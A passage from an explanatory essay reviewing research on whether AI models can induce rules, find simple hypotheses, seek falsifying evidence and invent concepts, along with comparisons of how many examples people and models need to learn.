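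*InductionBench* can't show whether induction is harder than deduction, because it has no version in which the model only applies a given function. Its inductive task also requires a lot of deduction. To test a candidate rule, a model must work out what it implies for hundreds of strings, and a mistake may lead the model to reject the right rule or keep a wrong one. A person working without a computer would find this difficult too.

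### Preferring the simplest hypothesis

A model may find a rule that fits and still miss a simpler one. Sun and Saparov tested this with their puzzles about invented hierarchies of concepts. To take an example with real animals, suppose we know that rats and squirrels are rodents, and we observe that several particular rats and squirrels are mammals. "All rodents are mammals" explains every observation. "All rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together also explain them all, but that takes two hypotheses instead of one.

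Sun and Saparov counted an answer as weakly correct if it explained all the observations, and as strongly correct if it also matched the simplest set of hypotheses. They also scored each answer by the average number of observations its hypotheses helped to explain, divided by the average for the best set. In one example, the best set has three hypotheses that each help to explain three observations. A rival set has five hypotheses that help to explain 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 observations, an average of 2, so its score is 2/3.

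When the hierarchy had one level and one missing fact, all the models in the main comparison were over 80% accurate by both standards. With several missing facts, most fell below 50% when a second level was added. At four levels, their hypotheses still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but were hardly ever the simplest. Some hypotheses reversed the missing fact, such as "all mammals are cats" instead of "all cats are mammals", and others just repeated the observations.

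The revised version of the study adds o3 and GPT-5.4, a model from 2026. Both did much better than Llama 3 70B, and in the smaller hierarchies they explained the observations almost perfectly. They were noticeably worse at finding the simplest explanation, and their performance on this fell faster as the hierarchies grew. So this weakness had shrunk by 2026 but hadn't disappeared. The study of five uses of one rule, described in the previous section, likewise found that models from 2026 could often draw the right grid but couldn't do everything else the rule allows.

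Sun and Saparov's conclusion that models can't match human parsimony goes further than their evidence. They compared their quality score with people's ratings of hypotheses, but those ratings don't show how often people would find the simplest explanation themselves.

### Answers that a program can check

Reasoning models learn largely from answers that a program can check, which may be why their induction is weaker than their deduction. A program can verify every step of a formal proof, but it can only test an induced rule on more cases, and a wrong rule may pass them all.

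Some evidence supports this explanation. The misplaced arithmetic in the card games is what we might expect from models trained heavily on mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues also compared a general Qwen model with one of the same size with extra mathematical training. Given 64 examples of altered arithmetic, the general model got 35% right. The mathematical model got 20%, about what it would have got by ignoring the changes.

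But none of these studies trained the same model with different kinds of reward, so the explanation is still a guess. Checkable rewards can also be used for induction if whoever sets the problem knows the rule and keeps some cases hidden. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this method to train one model on three kinds of inference. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. If the program squares its input, the three tasks are:

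- *Deduction.* The model sees the program and the input 5, and has to predict 25.
- *Abduction.* The model sees the program and the output 25, and has to find an input that produces it. The computer runs the program on the model's answer, so −5 is as good as 5.
- *Induction.* The model sees half of a set of input–output pairs and a short message about the program, and has to write a program that fits. The computer tests this program on all the pairs, including the hidden half.

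The hidden pairs stop the model from succeeding by listing the answers it has seen. The message is included because infinitely many programs fit the visible pairs. It makes the reward workable, but it also makes the induction easier, since it may reveal a good part of the rule. The abduction is also narrower than the kind philosophers describe, because the model is given the exact program that ran, whereas someone who suspects swapped digits in a notebook can't be sure what happened.

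The same model also invents the problems. It gets no reward for a problem it always solves or never solves. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a problem it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in seven earns 0.125. This pushes the model to invent problems it can only just solve. Before training, it built a stock of problems from a single program, which returned its input unchanged.

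This method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for programming from 40.2% to 50.4% on tests of mathematics and coding. The model's mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the method trained it only on programs. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. The method raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter model by 5.7 points and that of a 14-billion-parameter model by 13.2. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, as the Qwen models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

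Zhao and colleagues also observed that the model's written reasoning lengthened most on abduction, where it tried one input after another until the output matched. On induction, it often wrote a plan in the comments of its program. The results show that a model can practise induction with checkable rewards, and that practising all three tasks together improved its mathematics and coding. But of the three skills, they directly tested only deduction and abduction, so it is unclear how much better the model became at finding rules.

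### Whether the predicted order holds

Mathematics is the best evidence that machines deduce well. Hua and colleagues note that by early 2025, o1 and o3 had solved many existing reasoning benchmarks fully or in part, and models have become much better at mathematics since. But finding a proof also involves guesses that the finished proof doesn't show, so success in mathematics isn't evidence of deduction alone.

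When a model has to do all the work itself, the studies that test both forms mostly find that it does worse at induction than deduction, as predicted. GPT-4 in base 9 and GPT-5 with altered arithmetic are examples. However, we should expect some gap from any solver, human or machine, because the inductive version requires finding the rule before applying it, which adds a step that can fail.

The gap between induction and deduction would support the claim of a barrier only if it stayed large as models improved. On altered arithmetic, the gap was 30 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9 for GPT-5, which scored 87% when it had to infer the change and apply it. None of these paired comparisons includes a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so we don't know how much of the gap remains.

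## Seeking evidence, finding explanations and inventing concepts

In all these comparisons, somebody else had chosen the examples, and the model only had to find the rule behind them. Scientists also have to decide what to observe, come up with explanations, and sometimes invent the concepts those explanations need. Two kinds of critic think machine learning falls short at these tasks, but they disagree about why.

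### Larson's missing inference

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Erik Larson accepts that machines can deduce and that machine learning does induction, but he thinks machines lack abduction. The Next Web gives an everyday example. You see that the street is wet and think of rain, but the sun is shining and the pavement is dry. Then you notice a street-washing tanker parked down the road and conclude that it wet the street. Larson says people make such guesses "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities".

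He gives two arguments that machine learning can't do this. The first is that a system that learns from data can only draw inferences already "in the data, so to speak", whereas people routinely go beyond anything they have seen. The second is that deduction, induction and abduction are formally distinct, so no combination of the first two will produce the third.

The second argument is weak. The three are distinct as forms of argument, but a system that learned by induction needn't be limited to induction afterwards. The clock network learned an exact method of adding by fitting examples. Models also do some abduction. In the simplest of Sun and Saparov's puzzles, for example, they could usually infer from Amy's traits that she belonged to an invented category.

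However, the prompt had already named the category, so the models did not have to supply an idea like the tanker themselves. These results therefore count against the claim that models can't do abduction at all, but they do little to weaken Larson's first argument.

### Knowledge without induction

Larson thinks machines can do induction and need something more. The philosopher Karl Popper thought nobody does induction, including scientists. We can deduce from a single black swan that not all swans are white, but a thousand white swans don't establish that they all are. Popper concluded that people gain knowledge by making bold conjectures and trying to refute them. He also denied that observation comes first. He once began a lecture by telling physics students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed, and they asked what they were supposed to observe.

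David Deutsch applied this to AI in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*. He had seen thousands of calendars, all showing years that began with 19. Yet he wasn't surprised when the year 2000 arrived, and he expected to wait 17,000 years for the next year beginning with 19. He could predict this because he had an explanation of how calendars work. Deutsch thinks machines could explain things too. He argues that artificial general intelligence must be possible because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. He blames the lack of progress on researchers who believe that minds work by extrapolating from experience.

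A learner that only counts how often the year has begun with 19 fails on his example, but one that also considers the rule "add 1 each year" can handle it, because that rule fits the same calendars and predicts the year 2000. These learners differ in which rules they consider, and a defender of induction can accept that this matters.

Another, more direct reply is that a learner doing trial and error, testing rules and discarding those that fail, is doing roughly what Popper recommended. Some programs, for example, solve ARC puzzles by writing thousands of candidate rules and keeping the ones that work. Popper also compared the growth of knowledge to natural selection, which computers can imitate.

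Critics can answer that such a learner only selects conjectures, because its designers fixed the space of possible rules in advance. This objection is good against the small learner that fitted a·n² + b·n + c, which could propose only rules of that form, but much weaker against a system that writes programs in a general-purpose language. Such programs can express every rule a computer can follow, so fixing the language in advance excludes none of them.

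The difficulty is finding a good conjecture in a space that large, and new concepts help. Suppose a language has 100 basic operations, and the right rule does the same five operations twice. There are 100¹⁰ sequences of ten operations, far too many to search. But if the learner has already stored those five operations as one new operation, the rule takes two steps, and there are only 101² = 10,201 two-step sequences. The new concept adds no rules to the space, but it makes this one easier to find. So the objection is better put as a doubt about whether machines can form concepts that make good conjectures easy to find, and whether they can test those conjectures well.

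### Testing a guess about three numbers

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task from 1960, the standard test of how people check their guesses. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He said whether each triple fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase, but many people first think of something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two. They then propose 8, 10, 12, hear "yes", and become more confident in the wrong rule.

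Of 29 participants, 6 announced the right rule on their first attempt, and 21 eventually found it. Those who were right first time had made, on average, 1.79 tests that contradicted their guess for each test that agreed with it. The others averaged 0.24, or about four agreeing tests for each contradictory one.

Psychologists have often called this habit confirmation bias, but Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that it isn't always a mistake. If your guess is broader than the rule, a case that fits the guess can refute it. Suppose you guess "increasing numbers" and the rule is "even numbers going up by two". Then 1, 2, 3 fits your guess but not the rule, so the answer "no" shows that your guess is wrong. Wason's task is hard because the usual guess is narrower than the rule, so every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, and only a triple that doesn't fit the guess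 can show that it is wrong.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven models a version of the task with new rules. Each starting triple fitted at least four rules. For example, 79, 43, 31 are all prime, are all positive, never increase, and include a prime. The models had 45 turns, and on each turn they guessed the rule and proposed a triple. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest. A model succeeded if any of its guesses was right, so the scores don't show whether it would have stopped at the right one.

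Models that tested against their guesses more often tended to succeed more often. But three Qwen models, which can run with or without a written chain of thought, complicate the picture:

| | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Contradictory tests per agreeing test, without | Contradictory tests per agreeing test, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
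| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking made all three models more successful even though they tested against their guesses less often. The improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from proposing better rules.

Two remedies that psychologists developed for people also helped. The first was an instruction to take a property of the last triple and try the opposite. The second was to ask the model for two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED, where MED meant everything that broke the hidden rule. A triple that broke the rule then gave information about MED instead of getting a discouraging "no". On average, the two remedies raised success from 42% to 56% for the models that wrote out their reasoning. For models that didn't, the second remedy sometimes reduced success, from 33% to 10% in the case of Qwen3-32B. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained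 models to imitate the improved behaviour, and these models then did better on a different task, working out which objects activate a machine.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with categories, partly because models have probably read about the original. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and guess "vertebrates" when the rule is "animals". A trout, a frog and a sparrow fit both rules, so the model has to propose something like a beetle, a crab and a worm to discover its mistake.

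GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of twelve models, found the rule in 75 of 100 games. No model without reasoning training got above 41%. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests fit its current guess, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning training. By this measure it sought confirmation less than even the successful people in Wason's study, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The games also start from examples that suggest too narrow a rule, so a model that always tested outside its guess would do well without understanding when that is useful.

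In a separate session, each model also judged the triples it had proposed, and some models judged them wrongly. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that these errors hardly affected success, but they checked only one test and one guess per game, so they may have missed many errors that mattered.

These studies suggest that models can seek evidence against their own guesses. Many models do it too rarely, as people do, but better models and simple instructions reduce the problem. GPT-6 Astra's efficient exploration of the ARC-AGI-3 games also suggests that models can seek such evidence. But the hidden rules in these tasks all used familiar concepts, such as "increasing" and "animal".

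### From orbits to a law of force

Finding the law behind some data can be harder than predicting the data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers falling objects and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't.

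Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that learns to predict orbits takes the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals and learned to predict the next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect.

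To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, they trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system and had it predict the rest. A network that already represented masses and distances should have needed few examples, but this network's predictions were poor.

They then repeated this on thousands of solar systems and used a program that searches through combinations of simple operations to find the formula that best described the network's answers. On five samples, the program found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time. The differing formulas show that the network's answers followed no single law.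 The network didn't necessarily use any of these formulas, since the search will fit some formula to any set of bad answers.

The network may have failed because an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, since heavy and light planets move around the sun in nearly the same way. The force depends on that mass, so the network couldn't work out the force from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues largely ruled out this explanation with a further check. They trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave it two known values from each orbit, but it still didn't find the law.

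Their results for the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn the distinctions between boards that affect the next move. When they trained networks on Othello moves and had them reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. Training to predict the next move doesn't reward a network for learning any other distinctions.

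Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were trained on plenty of physics. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, described only as an "outcome", and asked it to predict the rest. The masses within one solar system don't change, so the force was always a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from its sun. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had learned Newton's law, but apparently didn't recognise a case of it when the force wasn't labelled as a force.

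### Why the network missed Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to choices that Vafa's group made. The group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned this. It represented a circular orbit internally as four fuzzy clouds. A network can't calculate a force that depends on distance unless it represents positions accurately.

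They therefore gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The networks predicted orbits well but still didn't represent the force accurately. Instead, they had learned Kepler's solution, and the dimensions of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly from their internal vectors.

Newton's solution appeared when the network could see only the last two positions. Over a short time step t, a planet's motion is approximately

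next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t².

The first two terms keep the planet moving in a straight line at constant speed, and the last one bends its path towards the sun. Two positions aren't enough to fit an ellipse, so a network that sees only two has to calculate the acceleration. When the network was limited to two positions, a simple linear readout of its vectors accounted for 99.9% of the variation in force, compared with about 90% when it could see 100.

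This is a good reply to the claim that the first experiment shows transformers can't represent physical laws, but it is less convincing evidence that a machine discovered one. All of Liu's planets orbited a sun of the same mass, whereas the suns in Vafa's data varied in mass. When the sun's mass is unknown, two positions don't determine the third, so the restriction that produced Newton's solution would no longer be enough. Liu's team also chose that restriction because they knew the form of Newton's law, and they knew to look for force inside the network. They accept that the network never produces an equation.

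The network that used Kepler's method also predicted better over long periods, because ellipses fitted to many points are less sensitive to noise. Training a network only to predict orbits therefore does not favor Newton's law. Newton favored it because he wanted one explanation for the Moon and for objects falling on Earth, but these networks were given no data on falling objects.

### Models that have read only old books

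A language model that explains relativity may just be repeating what it has read. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this by giving a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of competing theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's account based on an aether, and asking which one reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when the prompt used the real names. With the names replaced, it was right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It scored 100% on relativity, because the formula is recognisable under any names, and about 35% on the other four cases.

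There were only five cases, and the researchers had made up two of them. The model can't have read about those two, but it also did much worse on them when the names changed, so meaningful names must do more than help it recall history.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge doesn't reliably work, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on the question. Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. The largest of these, Talkie, was released in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *Introducing talkie* suggests testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935 or Turing's machines of 1936. It also repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether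 a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

So far this is only a proposed test, and the data will have to be cleaner before anyone can trust a positive result. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* reports that Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president from 1933. Such facts could easily get in through modern introductions to old books or wrongly dated scans. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off date suggests that the training data includes later text. The check can detect leaked facts about events more easily than leaked ideas, which may appear in a text without any date or name.

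One project has gone further and used reinforcement learning to train a model to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay, according to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. The model scored 0.58 on the project's physics test, and a later version did better. But v6 seems to have used the project's standard base model, which, according to another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, was trained on some text from after 1900. Whoever chose the observations also knew which ones would turn out to matter, whereas physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles, most of which led nowhere.

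A failure would also be hard to interpret, because these models are small and were trained on far less text than current ones. *InquiTree* (2026) uses a method that works with current models, comparing how well research agents handle papers published before and after their training data ends. The agents did worse on the later papers, and *InquiTree* concludes that they can't yet extrapolate well enough to lead research. However, publication dates are only a rough guide to what is new, and the later papers may also have been harder.

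### Proving a conjecture and introducing a notion

In mathematics, proving a stated conjecture is different from introducing a new concept, though people easily confuse the two. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to define a Boolean algebra, the system behind the logic of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 a program by William McCune proved that they were. Mathematicians had failed to prove this for about sixty years, but they had supplied the question and all its terms, and the program's proof was a chain of equations. When someone introduces a new concept, there is no stated target to reach, and someone has to judge whether the concept is worth having.

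Douglas Lenat, who later started CYC, wrote a program called AM in the 1970s that tried to do this. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for changing definitions and deciding which results were interesting. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, which Lenat recognised and gave their usual names. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna complained that his published account didn't match what the program did. In the same year Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded that AM owed much of its success to the design of Lisp, the language it was written in. Small changes to a short Lisp program often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics.

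Later programs need less human judgement. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, solves a set of problems by writing programs. It then looks for pieces that recur in its solutions and stores a piece as a new operation if this makes the solutions shorter overall, which is the saving calculated above. Starting from basic operations on lists, it built an operation for finding the largest number, used it to build another for finding the nth largest, and used that one to sort a list. DreamCoder was not given these concepts, but people already had them and chose the problems that made them useful.

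A collaboration between DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford, also in 2021, led to a notion that was new to mathematicians. The team trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from geometric measurements. The network did this surprisingly well, and its predictions depended mainly on three measurements. The mathematicians combined these three into a quantity they named the "natural slope" and guessed how it was related to the signature. Their first guess was false, but they proved a corrected version.

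Ernest Davis, who had also criticised the Bayesian models of human learning, argued that the reports overstated the network's role. He thought an ordinary statistical analysis would probably have picked out the same measurements. If he is right, the case is little evidence about neural networks in particular, though a program would still have pointed to the pattern. Either way, the mathematicians decided that the pattern deserved a name and worked out what was true about it.

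## How many examples people and models need

Many critics now accept that machines can do induction, but say that they need far more examples than people do and that what they learn carries over to fewer new situations. This is the mildest version of premise 3.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that another student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. His evidence was mostly everyday experience, such as a model that introduces a second bug when it fixes the first, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He thinks machines can learn more efficiently, since people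 show that it's possible, but he wouldn't describe his ideas for achieving it. He also spoke of an end to the "age of scaling". The Decoder (2025) reports that he clarified a few days later that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay from the same month, quantifies the gap using the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level by imitating human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay compares this with a generous estimate for a professional player of 16 hours of practice a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total. On these figures, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

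Counting every hour of the player's life would only reduce the ratio to about 1,700. But the player spent most of those hours on other things, and could already see, read instructions and understand that armies need supplies before starting the game. AlphaStar learned only from StarCraft. After an enormous amount of varied training, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly all levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games. So a machine can look like a very slow or very fast learner, depending on which stage of its learning we count.

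### Words heard and words read

For language, we can estimate how many words both people and models learn from. Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 40 million by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an estimate of 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in four years. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. The higher rate adds up to 84 million words by age twelve. The average person of college age has encountered about 350 million words, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026).

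DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a current open model, trained on 33 trillion tokens, as its developers report in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At three-quarters of a word per token, a rule of thumb for English, that is about 25 trillion words. Dividing by the human figures gives:

| Age | Words met | Words the model read for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (upper limit) | 40 million | 625,000 |
| 4 | 19 million | 1.3 million |
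| 12 (higher rate) | 84 million | 300,000 |
| College age | 350 million | 71,000 |

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts training sets into years of listening, assuming that a person hears 30,000 words a day and that each token is one word. By that method, a person would need about three million years to hear DeepSeek's training text.

But these ratios don't measure how many words a model needs in order to learn what a child knows, because DeepSeek's training text also covers programming, law and chemistry, which no three-year-old has learned. A fairer test is to give a model about as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

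### Training on a child's allowance

The BabyLM challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits how much text language models may train on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Models in the Strict track may train on up to 100 million words, and those in the Strict-Small track on up to 10 million. They may train on the same text repeatedly, usually about ten times, up to a total of a billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small. A new track mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants may also use a larger model from an approved list as a teacher. Any text the teacher generates counts towards the limit, but the text it was trained on doesn't.

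*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives scores for the Strict track. The table compares guessing, the contest's GPT-2 baseline, and a new model that learns how to split words into tokens.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the grammatical sentence of two | 50.0% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| Basic world knowledge | 50.0% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Applying known properties to new concepts | 50.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
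| Everyday physical actions | 37.5% | 36.6% | 40.0% |
| Keeping track of objects that move | 20.0% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

These models learned a good deal of grammar, but on the other tests they did little better than guessing. If a key moves from a drawer to a box, they can't reliably tell where it is.

Results on the smaller track are similar. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their entry led the leaderboard on 8 September with an average of 42.25 over nine measures. The eight best models from other entrants scored between 40.67 and 41.80. The average includes measures such as how well a model's predictions explain people's reading times, so it isn't the percentage of language a model understands. An AI research system did the work on the leading entry, from reading the literature to running the experiments.

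*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' account of the previous contest, reports a more basic limitation. The organisers had hoped to test some skills by prompting, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't robustly learn from examples in a prompt. The paper cites a finding by Olsson's group that induction heads form after 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. A Strict entry reads at most a billion words, so its training may end before it can learn from examples in a prompt.

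The contest is only a rough imitation of childhood. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, note that researchers disagree about what child-like text should contain. Only about 10% of the training data for the second contest's winner was speech addressed to children. Models are also trained on the same text several times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Bazin and colleagues found that more realistic text had mixed effects and that models trained on it generally remained below people on tests of grammar, so these differences may not explain the models' shortcomings.

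Models can also learn a different rule from people when given similar evidence. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who had heard only simpler questions might move the first "is" instead, producing "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on 8.5 million words of speech to children, near the low end of what a three-year-old has heard. The networks preferred questions formed by word order, a kind of mistake that children very rarely make. This supports both the claim about generalisation and the one about quantity, though only for small networks.

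### Why later words take fewer examples

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank measured this change using parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese.

In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If each word heard counted equally throughout childhood, κ would be 1. Suppose a child has a 5% chance of saying a word at 18 months. At 24 months, the chance is below 7% if κ is 1 and 55% if κ is 11. Frank's estimates of κ for the children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ values clustered around 1.

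Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, which may explain some of the acceleration. Children may also get better at learning by using words and grammar they already know to work out new words. Parents' reports partly measure how well children can speak, so the figures may exaggerate the change in learning itself. Still, the models showed no acceleration at all. Frank notes that language models do develop in-context learning, but typically only after training on far more text than a child receives.

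### Learning a letter from one example

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015), studied fast learning outside language. It used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each person or model was given one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. People made errors 4.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a standard image network and 8% for a network designed to compare pairs of images.

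The researchers' own program made errors 3.3% of the time. It represented each character as a procedure for drawing it, made up of strokes and the relations between them, such as one stroke starting where another ends. Given a drawing, the program looked for a procedure that was plausible in general and would produce that drawing. It could also draw the character again slightly differently. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right only 52% of the time.

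The program's lead in recognising characters didn't last. In a 2019 progress report, the same three researchers listed a neural network with an error rate of 1.5%, though it had trained on more characters and on altered copies of them. Networks limited to the original training set still did worse than people. The researchers also complained that most others had worked only on recognition, often in an easier version that mixed alphabets, and had neglected drawing new examples and inventing new characters. Boutin and colleagues tested drawing with simple sketches in *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) and found that image-generating networks had begun to close the gap with people but were still less original.

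The "one example" in this task is also a little misleading. The 2015 program had already trained on over 19,000 drawings, 20 for each of 964 characters from 30 other alphabets. The people in the experiment had been reading and writing for years.

### What people bring to the first example

The main reply to the critics generalises this point. A person who learns something from three examples also relies on years of experience and a brain shaped by evolution. We should therefore compare that background with a model's pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text, and compare the person's three examples with the examples in the model's prompt. Learning theory supports this reply, because a learner needs fewer examples when the right rule is more probable under its prior. For example, the regression transformer described earlier needed only about 20 examples to learn a new function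 after training on millions of others. More examples can also make up for a weak prior, as with the small network that solved far more grid puzzles with 24 examples than with 3.

Sutskever accepts part of this reply. He thinks evolution probably helped people a great deal with vision and movement, but not with mathematics or programming, which are too recent. If people also learn those quickly, he argues, they may simply have a better learning method. This is a good argument against an inborn talent for programming, but a weaker one against a general preference for certain kinds of explanation, which evolution could have produced for other reasons and which would also help with programming.

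The genome is also too small for people to have inherited anything as detailed as a trained model's weights. Its three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each. People could still have inherited a compact prior and a good way of learning, which could have evolved over an immense number of lives. Experience within one life doesn't explain the difference in words, since the table above already includes everything a college-age person has heard or read.

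Researchers can test whether networks can use a compact prior of this kind. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) used a made-up language whose words stood for coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green one, and "dax fep" means three red ones, then "wif fep" should mean three green ones. After 14 examples, people answered new combinations correctly about 81% of the time.

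A small transformer did about as well, at 82%, after training on 100,000 other languages of this type. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network couldn't rely on memorising them and had to learn how to use the examples it was given. Its training data also included some typical human mistakes, which partly explains why its errors resembled people's. It got everything wrong on another test that required longer outputs than those in its training. The network had acquired a strong prior for the kinds of combination it was trained on, but had apparently learned little that applied beyond them.

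Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, chose the prior explicitly. They started from a Bayesian model that gives each possible artificial language a probability. In one such language, every sentence is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. Their method had three steps:

1. Draw a language at random from the Bayesian prior.
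2. Train a temporary copy of the network on a few sentences of that language.
3. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a copy would learn the language better next time.

After training on 25,000 languages, the network could learn a new one from a few sentences roughly as well as the Bayesian model could. McCoy and Griffiths then trained it on about 8.6 million words of English spoken to children. It predicted new text only slightly better than a network that started from random weights, though it handled some grammatical patterns better. The small gain makes sense because a better prior saves a fixed number of examples, which matters much more when there are ten examples than when there are millions.

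*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) tests the same idea with existing structured data, such as piano pieces, by training networks on it before training them on language. Together, these experiments show that ordinary networks can learn quickly if they start with a suitable prior. They don't show that pretraining on ordinary text is an efficient way to acquire one, and BabyLM suggests it isn't.

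### What the word counts leave out

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* warns that comparing tokens may mislead because children also see, hear and touch things. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has popularised a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, also come to about 10¹⁴ bytes, so by this count the child has no advantage in efficiency.

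But most visual input is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk without it. Adding pictures hasn't helped small language models much so far. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in BabyLM's track for text with images beat the organisers' baselines, which is one reason the organisers dropped the separate track. This may only show that nobody knows how to use the pictures well.

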